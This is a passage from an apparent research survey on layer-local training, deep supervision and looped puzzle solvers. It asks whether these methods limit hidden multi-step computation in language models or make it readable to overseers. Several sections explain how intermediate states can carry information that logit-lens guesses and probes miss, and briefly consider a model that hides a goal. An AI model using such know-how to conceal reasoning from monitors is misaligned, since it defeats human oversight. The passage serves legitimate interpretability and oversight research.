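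The contrastive experiment used the same model and the same single cut as the version that lost 0.028 nats, but it lost 0.154 nats because the block learned to identify positions and documents. The extra 0.126 nats come from a badly chosen objective, and there is no sign that the model planned any less.

Replacing the simplest head with one that contained a transformer layer closed 22% to 41% of the gap. This result is harder to interpret because the experiment changed several things at once. The new head might give the block a better training signal, or it might restore some of the reward for deferred computation, since it adds both attention and depth.

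The four-block model with the simplest heads lost 0.132 nats at 125 million parameters, close to the myopia gap of 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 at almost the same size. The similarity means little because the two experiments used different text and passage lengths, and because the isolated blocks could still learn to prepare for later tokens through attention within each block.

A small gap doesn't show that planning survived either, because this average, like the myopia gap, can hide large losses on rare tokens. But a 12-layer block has ample depth for a two-hop question, so the two-block model might answer such questions as well as an ordinary model. Testing the isolated models on problems with a controlled number of hidden steps would show whether they lost this ability, but no published experiment appears to have done this.

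### What later training could restore

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and many then use reinforcement learning. If this later training is end-to-end, error signals from the output again reach every layer, and training again rewards deferred computation from the first update.

Two results suggest that the computation itself could return, though how fast is unknown. AlexNet's first layer resumed learning once the other layers joined it. Curth and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to combine family relationships partway through a story, although the loss covered only the final answer. Those models had already had ordinary pretraining, so a model trained in isolated blocks might take longer to learn the same thing.

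The alternative is to keep the later training local too. In *Rethinking Local Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested one version, LoPT, on existing models. They put one stop-gradient at the midpoint of the network, so the task trains only the upper half. The lower half learns to produce activations from which a small head can reconstruct the input token vectors. Some models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, which would let the task's gradient change the input embeddings despite the stop-gradient. LoPT prevents this by using a separate matrix for each.

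The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models usually solve by writing out their working. Stopping the gradient halfway did not reduce the gains:

| Model | Before | End-to-end | Gradient stopped at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.1% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
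| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.0% |

Freezing the lower half of Qwen2.5-7B still produced 87.6%. Most of the improvement on these problems therefore came from changes in the upper half, which used features the lower half already had.

LoPT also preserved abilities that the new training did not cover. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B end-to-end on general instructions, its GSM8K score fell from 69.7% to 46.6%. With LoPT, it rose to 72.1% instead. Adding more boundaries did not clearly help. When the training data was mathematics examples, dividing Qwen2.5-7B into four parts instead of two lowered its GSM8K score from 87.2% to 85.6%.

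These results suggest that local post-training is practical, but they do not show that it limits planning. All the models had ordinary pretraining, and LoPT kept their lower halves close to the original weights, so anything those layers had learned to compute for later layers could remain available. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 14 layers of the upper half also still learn together from the reward for the whole answer. They can learn new multi-step computations, and the model can learn to choose tokens for their later effects.

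LoPT's lower half has no layer-local prediction objective either, because reconstructing the input does not require it to predict anything. When Shi and colleagues tried a next-token loss there instead, they damaged the model. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics examples, they compared the results on GSM8K and on average over seven tests:

| Training of the lower half | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
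|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning of the model | 83.5% | 71.5% |
| End-to-end | 86.8% | 70.2% |
| Reconstruction | 87.2% | 70.7% |
| Reconstruction and a next-token loss with a weight of 0.01 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Next-token loss alone | 43.0% | 51.5% |

This damage is far larger than one would expect from a 0.03-nat increase in loss, but Moon and colleagues trained their blocks from scratch, so each later block could adapt to the predictions below it. Qwen2.5-7B had already been trained end to end, so its upper half depended on features the lower half had learned. The new loss then changed those features during a short period of fine-tuning.

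A model pretrained in isolated blocks might avoid this conflict, since its lower blocks would already predict the next token. During reinforcement learning, its developer could freeze those blocks or keep training them on their own losses. If they were frozen, any improvement would have to come from the last block, which in a four-block model contains only a quarter of the layers.

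## Adding a prediction loss to every layer: cost and readability

Deep supervision adds prediction losses at intermediate layers without cutting any gradients, so it is a milder change than training blocks in isolation. Training still rewards deferred computation, but an overseer might want deep supervision anyway if it made the middle of the network easier to read. Most developers who use it want to save computation by letting a model answer from an early layer, but their experiments also measure how well the supervised layers predict and how the added losses affect the final output.

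### How LayerSkip trains its layers

*LayerSkip*, a method that Meta researchers published in 2024, began with an analysis of Llama 1 7B, an ordinary model with 32 layers. While the model completed a Python function, the researchers applied its output head at every layer, much as the logit lens does. A token needed 23.45 layers on average, and even the "for" at the start of a loop, which looks easy to predict, needed all 32. The researchers argue that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for reaching its prediction early, so the network spreads its computation over all its layers.

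To change this, they trained every layer to predict the next token through the model's own output head. Earlier methods usually gave each layer a separate head. Sharing one head saves memory. Like SOLO's shared matrix, it also pushes the layers' outputs towards a common format, which should make them easier to read.

The training loss is a weighted average of the losses at the different layers. With layers numbered from 1 to L, the weights are in proportion to

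$$\lambda_m \propto \frac{s\,m(m-1)}{2}\quad(m<L),\qquad \lambda_L \propto (L-1)+\frac{s\,(L-1)(L-2)}{2}$$

where s, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the intermediate losses. The weights rise roughly with the square of the depth, because later layers find prediction easier, and the first layer's weight is zero. For Llama 2 7B, which also has 32 layers, the researchers set s to 0.2. If all the losses were active at once, layer 8 would have 0.5% of the total weight, layer 16 would have 2.2%, layer 31 would have 8.3% and the last layer 11.1%.

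Applying every loss at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that about 89% of the total weight would go to predictions that the full model never outputs, and those losses help shape all the layers below them.

The researchers' remedy was to switch the losses on and off. In the rotating schedule, every eighth layer of Llama 2 7B has an active loss, and the pattern shifts by one layer at each training step. Four losses are active at a time, and each layer's loss is active once every eight steps. In the gradual schedule, used for one fine-tuning task, the losses start at the top of the network and spread down one layer at a time, reaching the bottom halfway through training.

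*LayerSkip* also uses layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training. The chance of skipping rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum of 10% or 20% at the last. Dropout also encourages early predictions. When the last layer is skipped, the output head reads the vector from layer 31 instead, so for that example even the final loss trains layer 31 to produce a state the head can read.

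### What happened to the last layer

Meta's researchers took existing models and trained them further with both techniques, using 52 billion tokens for Llama 2 7B and 419 billion for Llama 3 8B. The table gives their accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and on TriviaQA, which requires the model to write an answer:

| Model and test | Last layer, original | Last layer, LayerSkip | Layer 16, original | Layer 16, LayerSkip |
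|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 46.0% | 43.1% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 58.5% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.5% | 60.5% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 65.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 14.8% |

*LayerSkip* greatly reduced the middle layer's prediction loss, which is what the added training losses target. On Wikipedia text, the loss at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B fell from about 7.5 nats to 2.1. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 11.6 nats, about what a model would score by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability, to 2.5. But even after training, layer 16 answered fewer than a quarter as many TriviaQA questions correctly as the last layer did, so the model still relied heavily on the layers above it.

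Adding a prediction loss to every layer hurt Llama 3 8B more than Llama 2 7B. Llama 3's score on GSM8K fell from 54.2% to 45.0%, while Llama 2's fell from 14.3% to 12.2%. The researchers note that Llama 3's middle layers were much further from making sensible predictions before this training, perhaps because Meta had trained it on far more text.

The final prediction loss did not reflect this. On Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B's last-layer loss improved slightly, from 1.73 to 1.68 nats, while the model's MMLU score fell by six points. As with ECHO, changes in average loss poorly predicted changes in ability.

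The baseline in these comparisons is the original model. A fairer baseline would have gone through the same additional training without the new losses or the dropout. Some of the decline may come from the new mixture of training text, which could also explain the better loss on Wikipedia.

A fine-tuning experiment avoids the problem. Meta's researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn requests into structured commands, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with *LayerSkip* (with s at its maximum of 1). The last layer's accuracy was 85.9% with the ordinary method and 82.9% with *LayerSkip*. The *LayerSkip* model still got 79.4% right when it stopped at layer 12 of 24, whereas the ordinary model got nothing right when the researchers removed its upper layers.

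To see what each technique contributes, they also pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on roughly 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens. With ordinary training, more text made the last layer better at predicting code but the middle layer much worse. Adding the intermediate losses prevented this, and layer dropout on its own reduced it. The losses therefore seem to be the main reason the middle layers stay readable. It is less clear which technique harms the last layer, because the scores in the table come from using both together, and the from-scratch models that used one or both did slightly worse than the ordinary ones on some tests and better on others.

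### A halfway loss in recursive Gemma

*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (Bae, 2025) varied the intermediate loss in experiments on Google's Gemma 2B, without any layer dropout. Bae first converted the 18-layer model into a "recursive" model with nine layers that each token passes through twice. After 15 billion tokens of further training, the recursive model averaged 51.7% on seven tests. Bae then tried several ways of making it predict the next token after the first pass, halfway through.

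Timing mattered. When the halfway loss was present throughout the conversion, the final accuracy was 50.2% instead of 51.7%, and the halfway accuracy was 49.2%. Bae got better final results by finishing the conversion first and then training on another 15 billion tokens with a small halfway loss. The survey *Looped Transformers* gives the results for different weights on that loss, with the weight on the final loss fixed at 1:

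| Weight on the halfway loss | Halfway accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% |

With a weight of 0.1 and an extra loss that trained the halfway prediction to match the final one, the model scored 48.0% halfway and 52.6% at the end. Giving the halfway loss half the weight of the final one, a more conventional choice, put too much emphasis on the halfway prediction. The final scores in the table are all above 51.7%, but the additional text may be the reason, so they don't rule out that the halfway loss lowers the final score.

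Bae also froze all the network's weights and trained only a small adjustment to the output head. The halfway accuracy stayed at about 35%, compared with 48% when he trained the network itself. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes in what the first pass computed or how it stored the result, though a more flexible readout might have recovered more from the frozen states.

A further comparison is more relevant to ordinary transformers, whose layers do not share weights. *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024), the paper in which these models first appeared, gives each pass small weight adjustments of its own, and a higher "rank" allows larger differences between the passes. Bae started from versions with 60 billion tokens of conversion training and added 15 billion more with a halfway weight of 0.1:

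| Model | Final accuracy before | Final accuracy after | Halfway accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passes identical | 54.9% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| Small differences (rank 64) | 55.8% | 54.0% | 40.8% |
| Larger differences (rank 512) | 58.4% | 56.2% | 41.7% |
| Full 18-layer model, no halfway loss | 58.6% | 57.3% | not measured |

In the last row, a control, training the full model on more of this text lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, so the first row's 0.9-point drop is not evidence that the halfway loss does harm. The other two recursive models lost 1.8 and 2.2 points, slightly more than the extra training alone would explain.

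Under the same training, letting the passes differ even slightly lowered halfway accuracy by about eight points. Bae's explanation is that identical passes must both produce usable predictions, whereas passes with their own weights can specialise, so that the first mainly does work that the second uses. This is deferred computation, and it persisted even though the first pass had its own prediction loss. That loss was weak, however, and Bae chose its weight to suit the model with identical passes. When he raised the loss weight to 0.3, the rank-64 model's halfway accuracy rose from 40.8% to 43.3%, and its final accuracy fell from 54.0% to 53.1%.

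### Newer models settle later

If ordinary models already formed their predictions early, an overseer would have less need for extra losses. The trend seems to run the other way. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared models from several generations, using a score that combines how much computation an early stop would save with how closely the layer agrees with the last one. For a model with L layers, the score at layer ℓ is

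$$A_\ell=\tilde S_\ell^{\,\alpha}\left(\frac{L-\ell}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

where S̃ is the similarity between the token scores at layer ℓ and those at the last layer, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α sets the balance between the two aims. The model's overall score is the average over all the layers before the last.

Llama 2 7B scored 0.52, Llama 3 8B scored 0.46 and the later Llama 3.3 scored 0.44. Models from other developers released in 2025, such as Gemma 3 (0.42) and Ministral 3 8B (0.44), also scored low. Exceptions include Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.51, more than its predecessors, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had the highest score, 0.59. Larger models also tended to score higher than smaller ones in the same family, so the trend may not hold for the largest commercial models.

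Wei and colleagues then let each model stop at the first layer whose scores were similar enough to the final ones. They set the threshold so that accuracy fell by at most five points on 100 questions per test. A model couldn't use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the final scores in advance. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, Llama 3 8B 0.2%, and GPT-OSS-20B 7.3%.

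Pretraining and instruction tuning both seem to contribute. Over successive pretraining snapshots of Pythia-12B, the middle layers' scores moved away from the final ones. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B reached its final scores at later layers than the version with pretraining alone. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) made a related measurement of how much each layer turns the residual-stream vector. In most models the middle layers turned it only slightly and the last layer sharply. In Pythia-12B, their measure of this final jump rose from 1.1 a fifth of the way through pretraining to 10.0 at the end.

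A low score can mean that a layer has not yet computed the answer, or that it holds the answer in a form the output head cannot use. Wei and colleagues could not tell these cases apart because they mostly tested models as released, without training new heads. They did include a *LayerSkip* version of Llama 3 8B, which scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the original. Extra losses can thus reverse the trend, though this model's gain came with the six-point drop on MMLU.

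If instruction tuning delays a model's predictions, the effects of supervising its layers during pretraining might wear off unless the developer continues that supervision afterwards. Shibata and colleagues found a more durable effect when they pretrained models of up to 3.4 billion parameters with a penalty on large turns in the hidden vector near the end of the network. In the largest model, the penalty cut the last layer's turn from the equivalent of about 32 degrees to about 5, and the large turn did not return after ordinary instruction tuning. Average accuracy after pretraining was slightly higher with the penalty, at 60.8% against 60.2%. The result shows that training can shape intermediate states without an obvious loss of ability and that the change can survive later training, although the penalty doesn't train any middle layer to predict a token.

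### What the guess leaves out

Even if a developer accepts the drawbacks of the added loss and every layer gives a sensible guess at the next token, that guess only summarizes the layer's state, which can hold much more information.

In ordinary models, applying the output head directly to an intermediate layer can give much lower accuracy than first passing that layer's vectors through the remaining layers. *SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied questions with one-token answers, such as the letter of the correct option. At an intermediate layer, it kept only the vectors for the first and last tokens of the prompt and passed them through the remaining layers. On a set of yes-or-no questions, applying the output head directly at layer 16 of LLaMA-7B gave no correct answers, because the most probable token was never the right word. Passing the two vectors through the upper layers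 gave 84.9% accuracy.

The upper layers still contribute to the answer in this test, so it doesn't prove that layer 16 had finished answering. But by that layer the model had gathered nearly everything it needed from the question into two vectors, and the direct guess revealed none of it. Training a linear map to convert intermediate states into final ones helps only partly. The map did almost as well as the two-vector method on science questions, but when Ma and colleagues used it on the yes-or-no questions, its best accuracy was 52.6%. All these models had been fine-tuned for the tasks with ordinary losses, so the hidden answers were not a sign of concealment.

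Supervising the middle layers should narrow this gap, because it trains their states to express the next token in a form the head can use. It doesn't train them to express anything else in that form, so the states can still hold a lot of information that the head doesn't reveal.

Let a layer's vector consist of two numbers, (1, b), in a chess-playing model with a vocabulary of three moves. The first number carries the prediction. The second is +1 if the model expects the opponent to reply with a capture and −1 if it doesn't. The output head multiplies the vector by this matrix, which has one row for each move:

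$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.01\\1&-0.01\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

| | Capture expected (b = +1) | No capture expected (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 1.99, 1.01, −0.01 |
| Probabilities | 66.8%, 24.1%, 9.0% | 66.2%, 24.8%, 9.0% |

Someone watching the layer's guesses would see the same top move with almost the same probability. But a later layer receives the vector itself, where the second number flips from +1 to −1, a change twice as large as the first number. The later layer's computation could easily depend on the opponent's expected reply.

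The second number does affect the output slightly. The ratio between the first two probabilities is 2.77 in one case and 2.66 in the other, so someone who knew the matrix and had exact probabilities could work out b. Real models are similar. Gemma 2B scores about 256,000 tokens using a vector of 2,048 numbers, according to *Relaxed Recursive Transformers*. With so many more scores than numbers, almost any change to the vector will alter some score a little. One exception is a change to the vector's overall length, which the normalisation step before the output head removes. Unread content would therefore lie mainly in directions that have a weak effect on the output rather than none.

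A layer's activations have plenty of room for information beyond its token prediction. Naming one token out of 256,000 conveys at most 18 bits, while 2,048 activations stored at 16 bits each take up 32,768 bits. A model can't reliably use all that capacity, but it would need very little of it to keep track of an opponent's reply.

The example also suggests that a prediction loss only weakly discourages storing an extra number like b. If the ideal probabilities are the ones the head would give with b = 0, storing b raises the layer's expected loss by about 0.00004 nats. *LayerSkip*'s weights for Llama 2 7B give layer 16's loss about a fifth of the final loss's weight. Ignoring the layers in between, training would keep b if it lowered the final loss by as little as 0.00001 nats. Gradient isolation would stop the final loss from rewarding b, but if b arose for some other reason, the layer's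 own loss would do little to remove it.

Experiments on supervised models are consistent with this. Shibata and colleagues found the jump at the last layer even in a *LayerSkip* version of Llama, whose middle layers had learned to predict the same tokens as the last. Two vectors can evidently point in quite different directions and still give similar predictions, although some of the change in direction must reflect real improvements in the prediction.

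An early guess may even leave the remaining layers with spare capacity to prepare for later tokens, which janus expected models to do whenever the next token is easy. When *LayerSkip*'s Llama 2 7B drafted text from layer 8, the full model accepted between 55% and 69% of the draft tokens, depending on the task. For many tokens, then, the layers above the eighth had little left to do for the current prediction beyond preserving it.

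A network's intermediate guess can also change from right to wrong, as Leela's did with some chess solutions. In the Python example that opened Meta's study, Llama 1 7B predicted the token "range" as early as layer 7, dropped it somewhere between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to it. Deep supervision should make such reversals less common, because every wrong guess adds to the loss.

### Training for readability itself

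A developer could instead choose the facts that matter and train the model to make them readable. For an assistant that manages files, one such fact is whether the user has withdrawn permission to delete something. The next token rarely reveals this, so a next-token loss at each layer would do little to make it readable. The developer could train a small probe to read it from the activations, then add the probe's error to the model's training loss or choose a training objective that makes the fact easier to read with a probe.

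Predicting further ahead is a natural candidate for such an objective. Later text often depends on facts like a withdrawn permission, so a model trained to predict that text would benefit from representing those facts clearly. But the same objective also rewards the model for preparing for later tokens, which layer-local training is meant to discourage. A developer who wants both a readable record of the situation and little hidden planning would therefore be training for conflicting goals.

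The approach also requires someone to label each piece of training text with whether the permission still stood. Such labelling is feasible for permissions and for the source of an instruction, but much harder for a model's aims, because nobody has a reliable set of examples labelled with what a model was really trying to do.

Readability training is likely to work best on ordinary facts about the task and worst on the concealed plans that worry safety researchers most. Tracking permissions accurately, for example, helps a model, and it usually does the model no harm if a probe can read them. But if a model had learned to hide a goal, exposing that goal would work against it, and an objective that scores only predictions would not reward exposing it.

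## Layer-by-layer losses that strengthen hidden reasoning

The case for layer-local training assumes that a layer trained only on its own prediction is unlikely to learn to contribute to a long hidden computation. The strongest evidence against this assumption comes from two small puzzle-solving networks from 2025. Both train with a separate loss at each stage of their computation and no gradient between stages, yet they solve puzzles that seem to need many hidden steps.

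### Puzzle solvers that learn one segment at a time

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters. It takes in a whole puzzle at once, such as a Sudoku grid, and fills in every cell without writing out any reasoning. HRM has two four-layer transformer modules that run in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the low-level module updates its state twice, and the high-level module then uses the result to update its own state once. Two cycles make up a segment, after which an output head turns the high-level state into a complete answer.

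The network can run 16 segments on one puzzle, each starting from the state that the last one left behind. If x is the puzzle and y the correct solution, training on segment m works like this, in simplified form:

$$z_m=F_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(z_{m-1}),\,x),\qquad L_m=\mathrm{loss}(h_\theta(z_m),\,y),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_m$$

Here z is the state, F is the segment, h is the output head, η is the size of the update and sg is a stop-gradient. The network computes a new state, compares its answer with the solution and adjusts its weights before the next segment begins. The gradient from an error in segment 10 therefore never reaches the computation in segment 9. Even within a segment, the gradient passes through only the last update of each module, which together make up 8 of the 24 layers.

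Wang and colleagues call this deep supervision, but it is closer to gradient isolation.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses a single two-layer network. TRM keeps a current answer and a separate scratch state. In each round, the network updates the scratch state six times and the answer once. A segment has three rounds, and only the last carries gradients. *Less is More* won first prize for papers in a contest on the ARC-AGI puzzles, according to the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

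The table shows how many test puzzles each network solved. "Direct prediction" is an ordinary eight-layer transformer that has to answer in one pass.

| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
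| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

A good conventional solver has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times on each Sudoku puzzle. The shortest route through each maze is more than 110 steps. In ARC-AGI, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The Sudoku and maze networks each learned from about 1,000 puzzles, plus altered copies in most cases. When Wang and colleagues trained on 3.8 million Sudokus instead, the one-pass transformer still solved only 16.9% of the puzzles, while HRM solved nearly all of them.

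However, these networks have very narrow abilities. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an HRM trained on ordinary 9×9 Sudokus solved none of the much easier 4×4 ones and could not run on larger grids.

### Which parts of the training matter

The two-level design seems to contribute little. In an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Jolicoeur-Martineau summarises, replacing HRM's modules with an ordinary transformer lowered ARC-AGI accuracy from 39.0% to 35.7%. Supervising one segment instead of several lowered it to 19%. More supervised segments also mean more computation, so the second comparison does not isolate the effect of the losses. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) adds that follow-up analyses also attributed a good share of the performance to the altered copies of training puzzles.

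One of Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations is more informative because it changed the gradients but not the forward computation. When the gradient passed through only the last two applications of TRM's network, as in HRM, the model solved 56.5% of the Sudokus. When it passed through all seven applications in the final round, the model solved 87.4%. Training early updates to help later ones therefore raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points, even though the gradient spanned only 14 layers.

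HRM does have one forward-looking loss. It trains a small extra head to estimate whether stopping now or continuing is more likely to end in a correct solution, which puts some pressure on the state to represent how the computation will turn out. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the part of this loss that looks ahead to the next segment, and accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.4%, so TRM's long computations don't depend on it.

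The ablations do not include a version of TRM whose gradients cross from one segment to the next, so end-to-end training might have produced an even better solver. The scores show that long hidden computation can develop without those gradients, but not that blocking them helps.

### Do these networks reason or guess?

To see what HRM was doing, Wang and colleagues decoded an answer from its state at each step. In mazes, it seemed to explore several routes at once, then drop the blocked ones. In Sudokus, it filled in digits, ran into conflicts and backtracked, much like a person trying one possibility at a time. They did not claim to have identified the algorithm it was using.

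Ren and Liu (2026) argue in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that the resemblance is misleading. Averaged over many Sudokus, HRM's loss falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle, it usually drops a little and then stays level for many segments before falling suddenly to zero, if it ever does. While the loss is level, the state often hovers near a false solution, a point that attracts nearby states even though some of its digits are wrong.

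HRM also failed on some puzzles with a single empty cell, and on nearly complete grids it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu attribute this to the training, which teaches every segment to solve very hard puzzles in one go and gives it little practice with nearly finished ones. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles fixed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. Ren and Liu then gave the network more chances by relabelling the digits in nine ways and running ten snapshots from different points in training, and took a vote among the runs that finished. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 96.9%.

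*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes the same network as gradually refining a solution. Freezing HRM's high-level state near the start of a Sudoku lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, but freezing it halfway through did much less harm. Swapping in the state from another puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle's clues. A plain transformer run repeatedly did slightly better than HRM, which agrees with the ARC Prize analysis.

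The two accounts are compatible, because Rodrigues and Kang mostly report averages, and Ren and Liu found that averaging hides the sudden jumps. For an overseer, whether the network is "reasoning" or "guessing" matters less than the many unwritten states it passes through before it settles on an answer. Those states are also hard to interpret. Rodrigues and Kang's linear probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule, yet removing the directions the probes used did no more damage than removing random ones.

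### How a local loss can teach search

A loss that rewards each segment for improving the current answer can produce search if the improvements build on one another. Ren and Liu note that once a segment turns a hard puzzle into a partial solution, the next segment has an easier puzzle. The loss doesn't need to reward the first segment for helping the second.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) shows this layer by layer in a simpler problem. The researchers gave small transformers a list of one-way connections between numbered points, along with a start and a goal, and the model had to name the next point on a route from the start to the goal. They used ordinary end-to-end training, then reconstructed how the six-layer models found their answers.

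For each point, the model stores a set of other reachable points at that point's position. Each layer merges these sets. If B's set contains D, for example, the layer can add everything in D's set to B's. In the best-trained model, Saparov and colleagues identified this algorithm in 92% to 99% of test graphs, depending on how far the model had to search. In an untrained model, the figure never exceeded 5%.

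To see what isolated layers might learn, imagine a route that runs from A through B, C and so on to J, with a second connection from A to a dead end, X. A model at A has to choose between B and X. It can choose correctly once B's set contains the goal:

| Layers completed | B's set | Most distant goal the model can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C, 2 steps from A |
| 1 | C, D | D, 3 steps from A |
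| 2 | C to F | F, 5 steps from A |
| 3 | C to J | J, 9 steps from A |

Now suppose training isolates each layer and gives it a head that can look up the sets at B and X. When the goal is D, layer 1 immediately lowers its own loss by merging C's set into B's. When the goal is E or F, layer 2 lowers its loss in the same way by making the next merge. When the goal is J, neither layer can answer yet, but both still make the merges they learned from shorter routes, because merging does not depend on where the goal is. Layer 3 then finishes the search.

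The weak point in the argument is that B's set can double in size only if sets have also been growing at distant points such as F, and merging at F doesn't improve layer 1's own answer. End-to-end training rewards merging at F directly. An isolated layer will do it only if it applies the same merging rule everywhere, which is plausible because a transformer uses the same weights at every position and any point could be the start of some other problem. If a layer learned to merge only near the start, B's set would grow one step at a time. Reaching J would then take seven layers instead of three, so isolation would slow the search but not prevent it.

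Models trained mostly on short routes can fail on long ones, even with end-to-end training. When Saparov and colleagues trained a model on random graphs, where the goal is usually close, it was 93% accurate on problems that required searching four steps ahead but only 26% accurate at five. Their models also rarely learned the task on larger graphs, and adding parameters didn't help. They suggest that looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, or training that starts with easier problems might work better. Layer-local losses could have an effect similar to starting with easier problems, since early layers can improve their own predictions only on those problems. Apparently no one has trained isolated layers on this task.

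### Search that pays only at the end

In the graph example, every merge immediately solves some training problem. Other kinds of search need steps that only help much later. A person stuck on a Sudoku may pencil in a 5, follow the consequences and find a contradiction. At first, the trial digit doesn't improve the answer and may make it worse. Training the segments in isolation doesn't reinforce such a step, because the step lowers only a later segment's loss.

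HRM's false solutions look like a case of this problem. Ren and Liu counted conflicts, meaning repeated digits in a row, column or box. Between one false solution and the true one, the count first rose slightly and then dropped to zero. A network that has learned to improve its answer at every segment may have trouble getting past that rise. This would also explain why fresh attempts help so much, since a new attempt can start beyond it.

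Isolation restricts this kind of search only between segments, and TRM's 31-point gain shows how much unrestricted search within a segment can matter.

Useful information can also cross a boundary without a loss that rewards it. TRM passes its scratch state from one segment to the next, although the stop-gradient prevents later errors from shaping it. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the answer and the scratch state into one, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. The merged version also had less state to use within each segment, so the drop may overstate the benefit of carrying scratch work over. In an example she decoded, the answer state corresponded to a Sudoku solution but the scratch state did not, so scoring the answer at every segment evidently does not make the rest of the computation readable.

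### What loops add

These puzzle solvers differ from an ordinary language model in an important way, because every segment uses the same weights. Their stop-gradients block the route through the state, but the weights offer another route. Over a whole puzzle, the shared weights learn from all M segments, while block m in an ordinary isolated stack learns from a single loss:

$$\text{looped: }\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta L_m\qquad\qquad \text{ordinary stack: }\;\nabla_{\theta^{(m)}}L_m$$

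Because the segments share weights, segment 1 can repair a nearly finished grid if segment 10 learns to. In an ordinary stack, each block would have to learn this skill separately. Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage when they shared weights between a transformer's upper and lower layers, which allowed both to look up facts. Sharing also keeps the format of the state consistent, because the same network writes the state and then reads it.

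A looped network can also run longer than it did in training. HRM models trained with a limit of 8 segments became more accurate when Wang and colleagues let them run for 16. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that on Sudoku-Extreme, HRM used an average of fewer than two segments per puzzle during training but all 16 in tests. An ordinary stack has a fixed number of layers, so it can't extend a search this way.

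Whether a local loss strengthens hidden reasoning also depends on the training target. A puzzle solver's loss always compares its answer with a complete solution that the solver could not find in one pass, whereas a next-token loss rewards search only when the next token depends on the result of that search, as when the token is a chess move. This difference may help explain why later segments keep improving HRM's answers, while the later blocks in Moon and colleagues' isolated language models added so little.

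Looped language models need few repetitions of their hidden computation to predict ordinary text well. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that run one block of layers up to eight times. At 140 million parameters, the loss was only about 0.02 bits per byte higher for a model trained to run the block three times than for one trained to run it eight times.

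The same experiments compared two ways of scoring the iterations. Let pₜ be the model's estimated probability of stopping after iteration t, hₜ the state at that point and ℓ(h) the loss on the prediction made from state h. Leaving out a penalty that favours early stops, the two losses are

$$\ell\Big(\sum_t p_t h_t\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t p_t\,\ell(h_t)$$

The loss on the left scores one prediction from a blend of all the states. Models trained this way predicted poorly from any single state, with a loss about 0.2 bits per byte higher. The loss on the right scores every iteration separately and largely fixed this, but only when the penalty was strong. Gradients ran through all eight iterations in both cases, so this was ordinary deep supervision.

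Scoring every iteration may help more on problems that require reasoning. *Looped Transformers* describes a reinforcement-learning method, RLTT, that uses the reward for a finished response to train the predictions at every iteration. A looped model with 2.6 billion parameters solved 86.0% of a set of mathematics problems after training with RLTT, compared with 71.6% when the reward trained only the last iteration's predictions. The model could also write out its reasoning, so the gain may not come entirely from silent computation.

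### Silent steps trained on written ones

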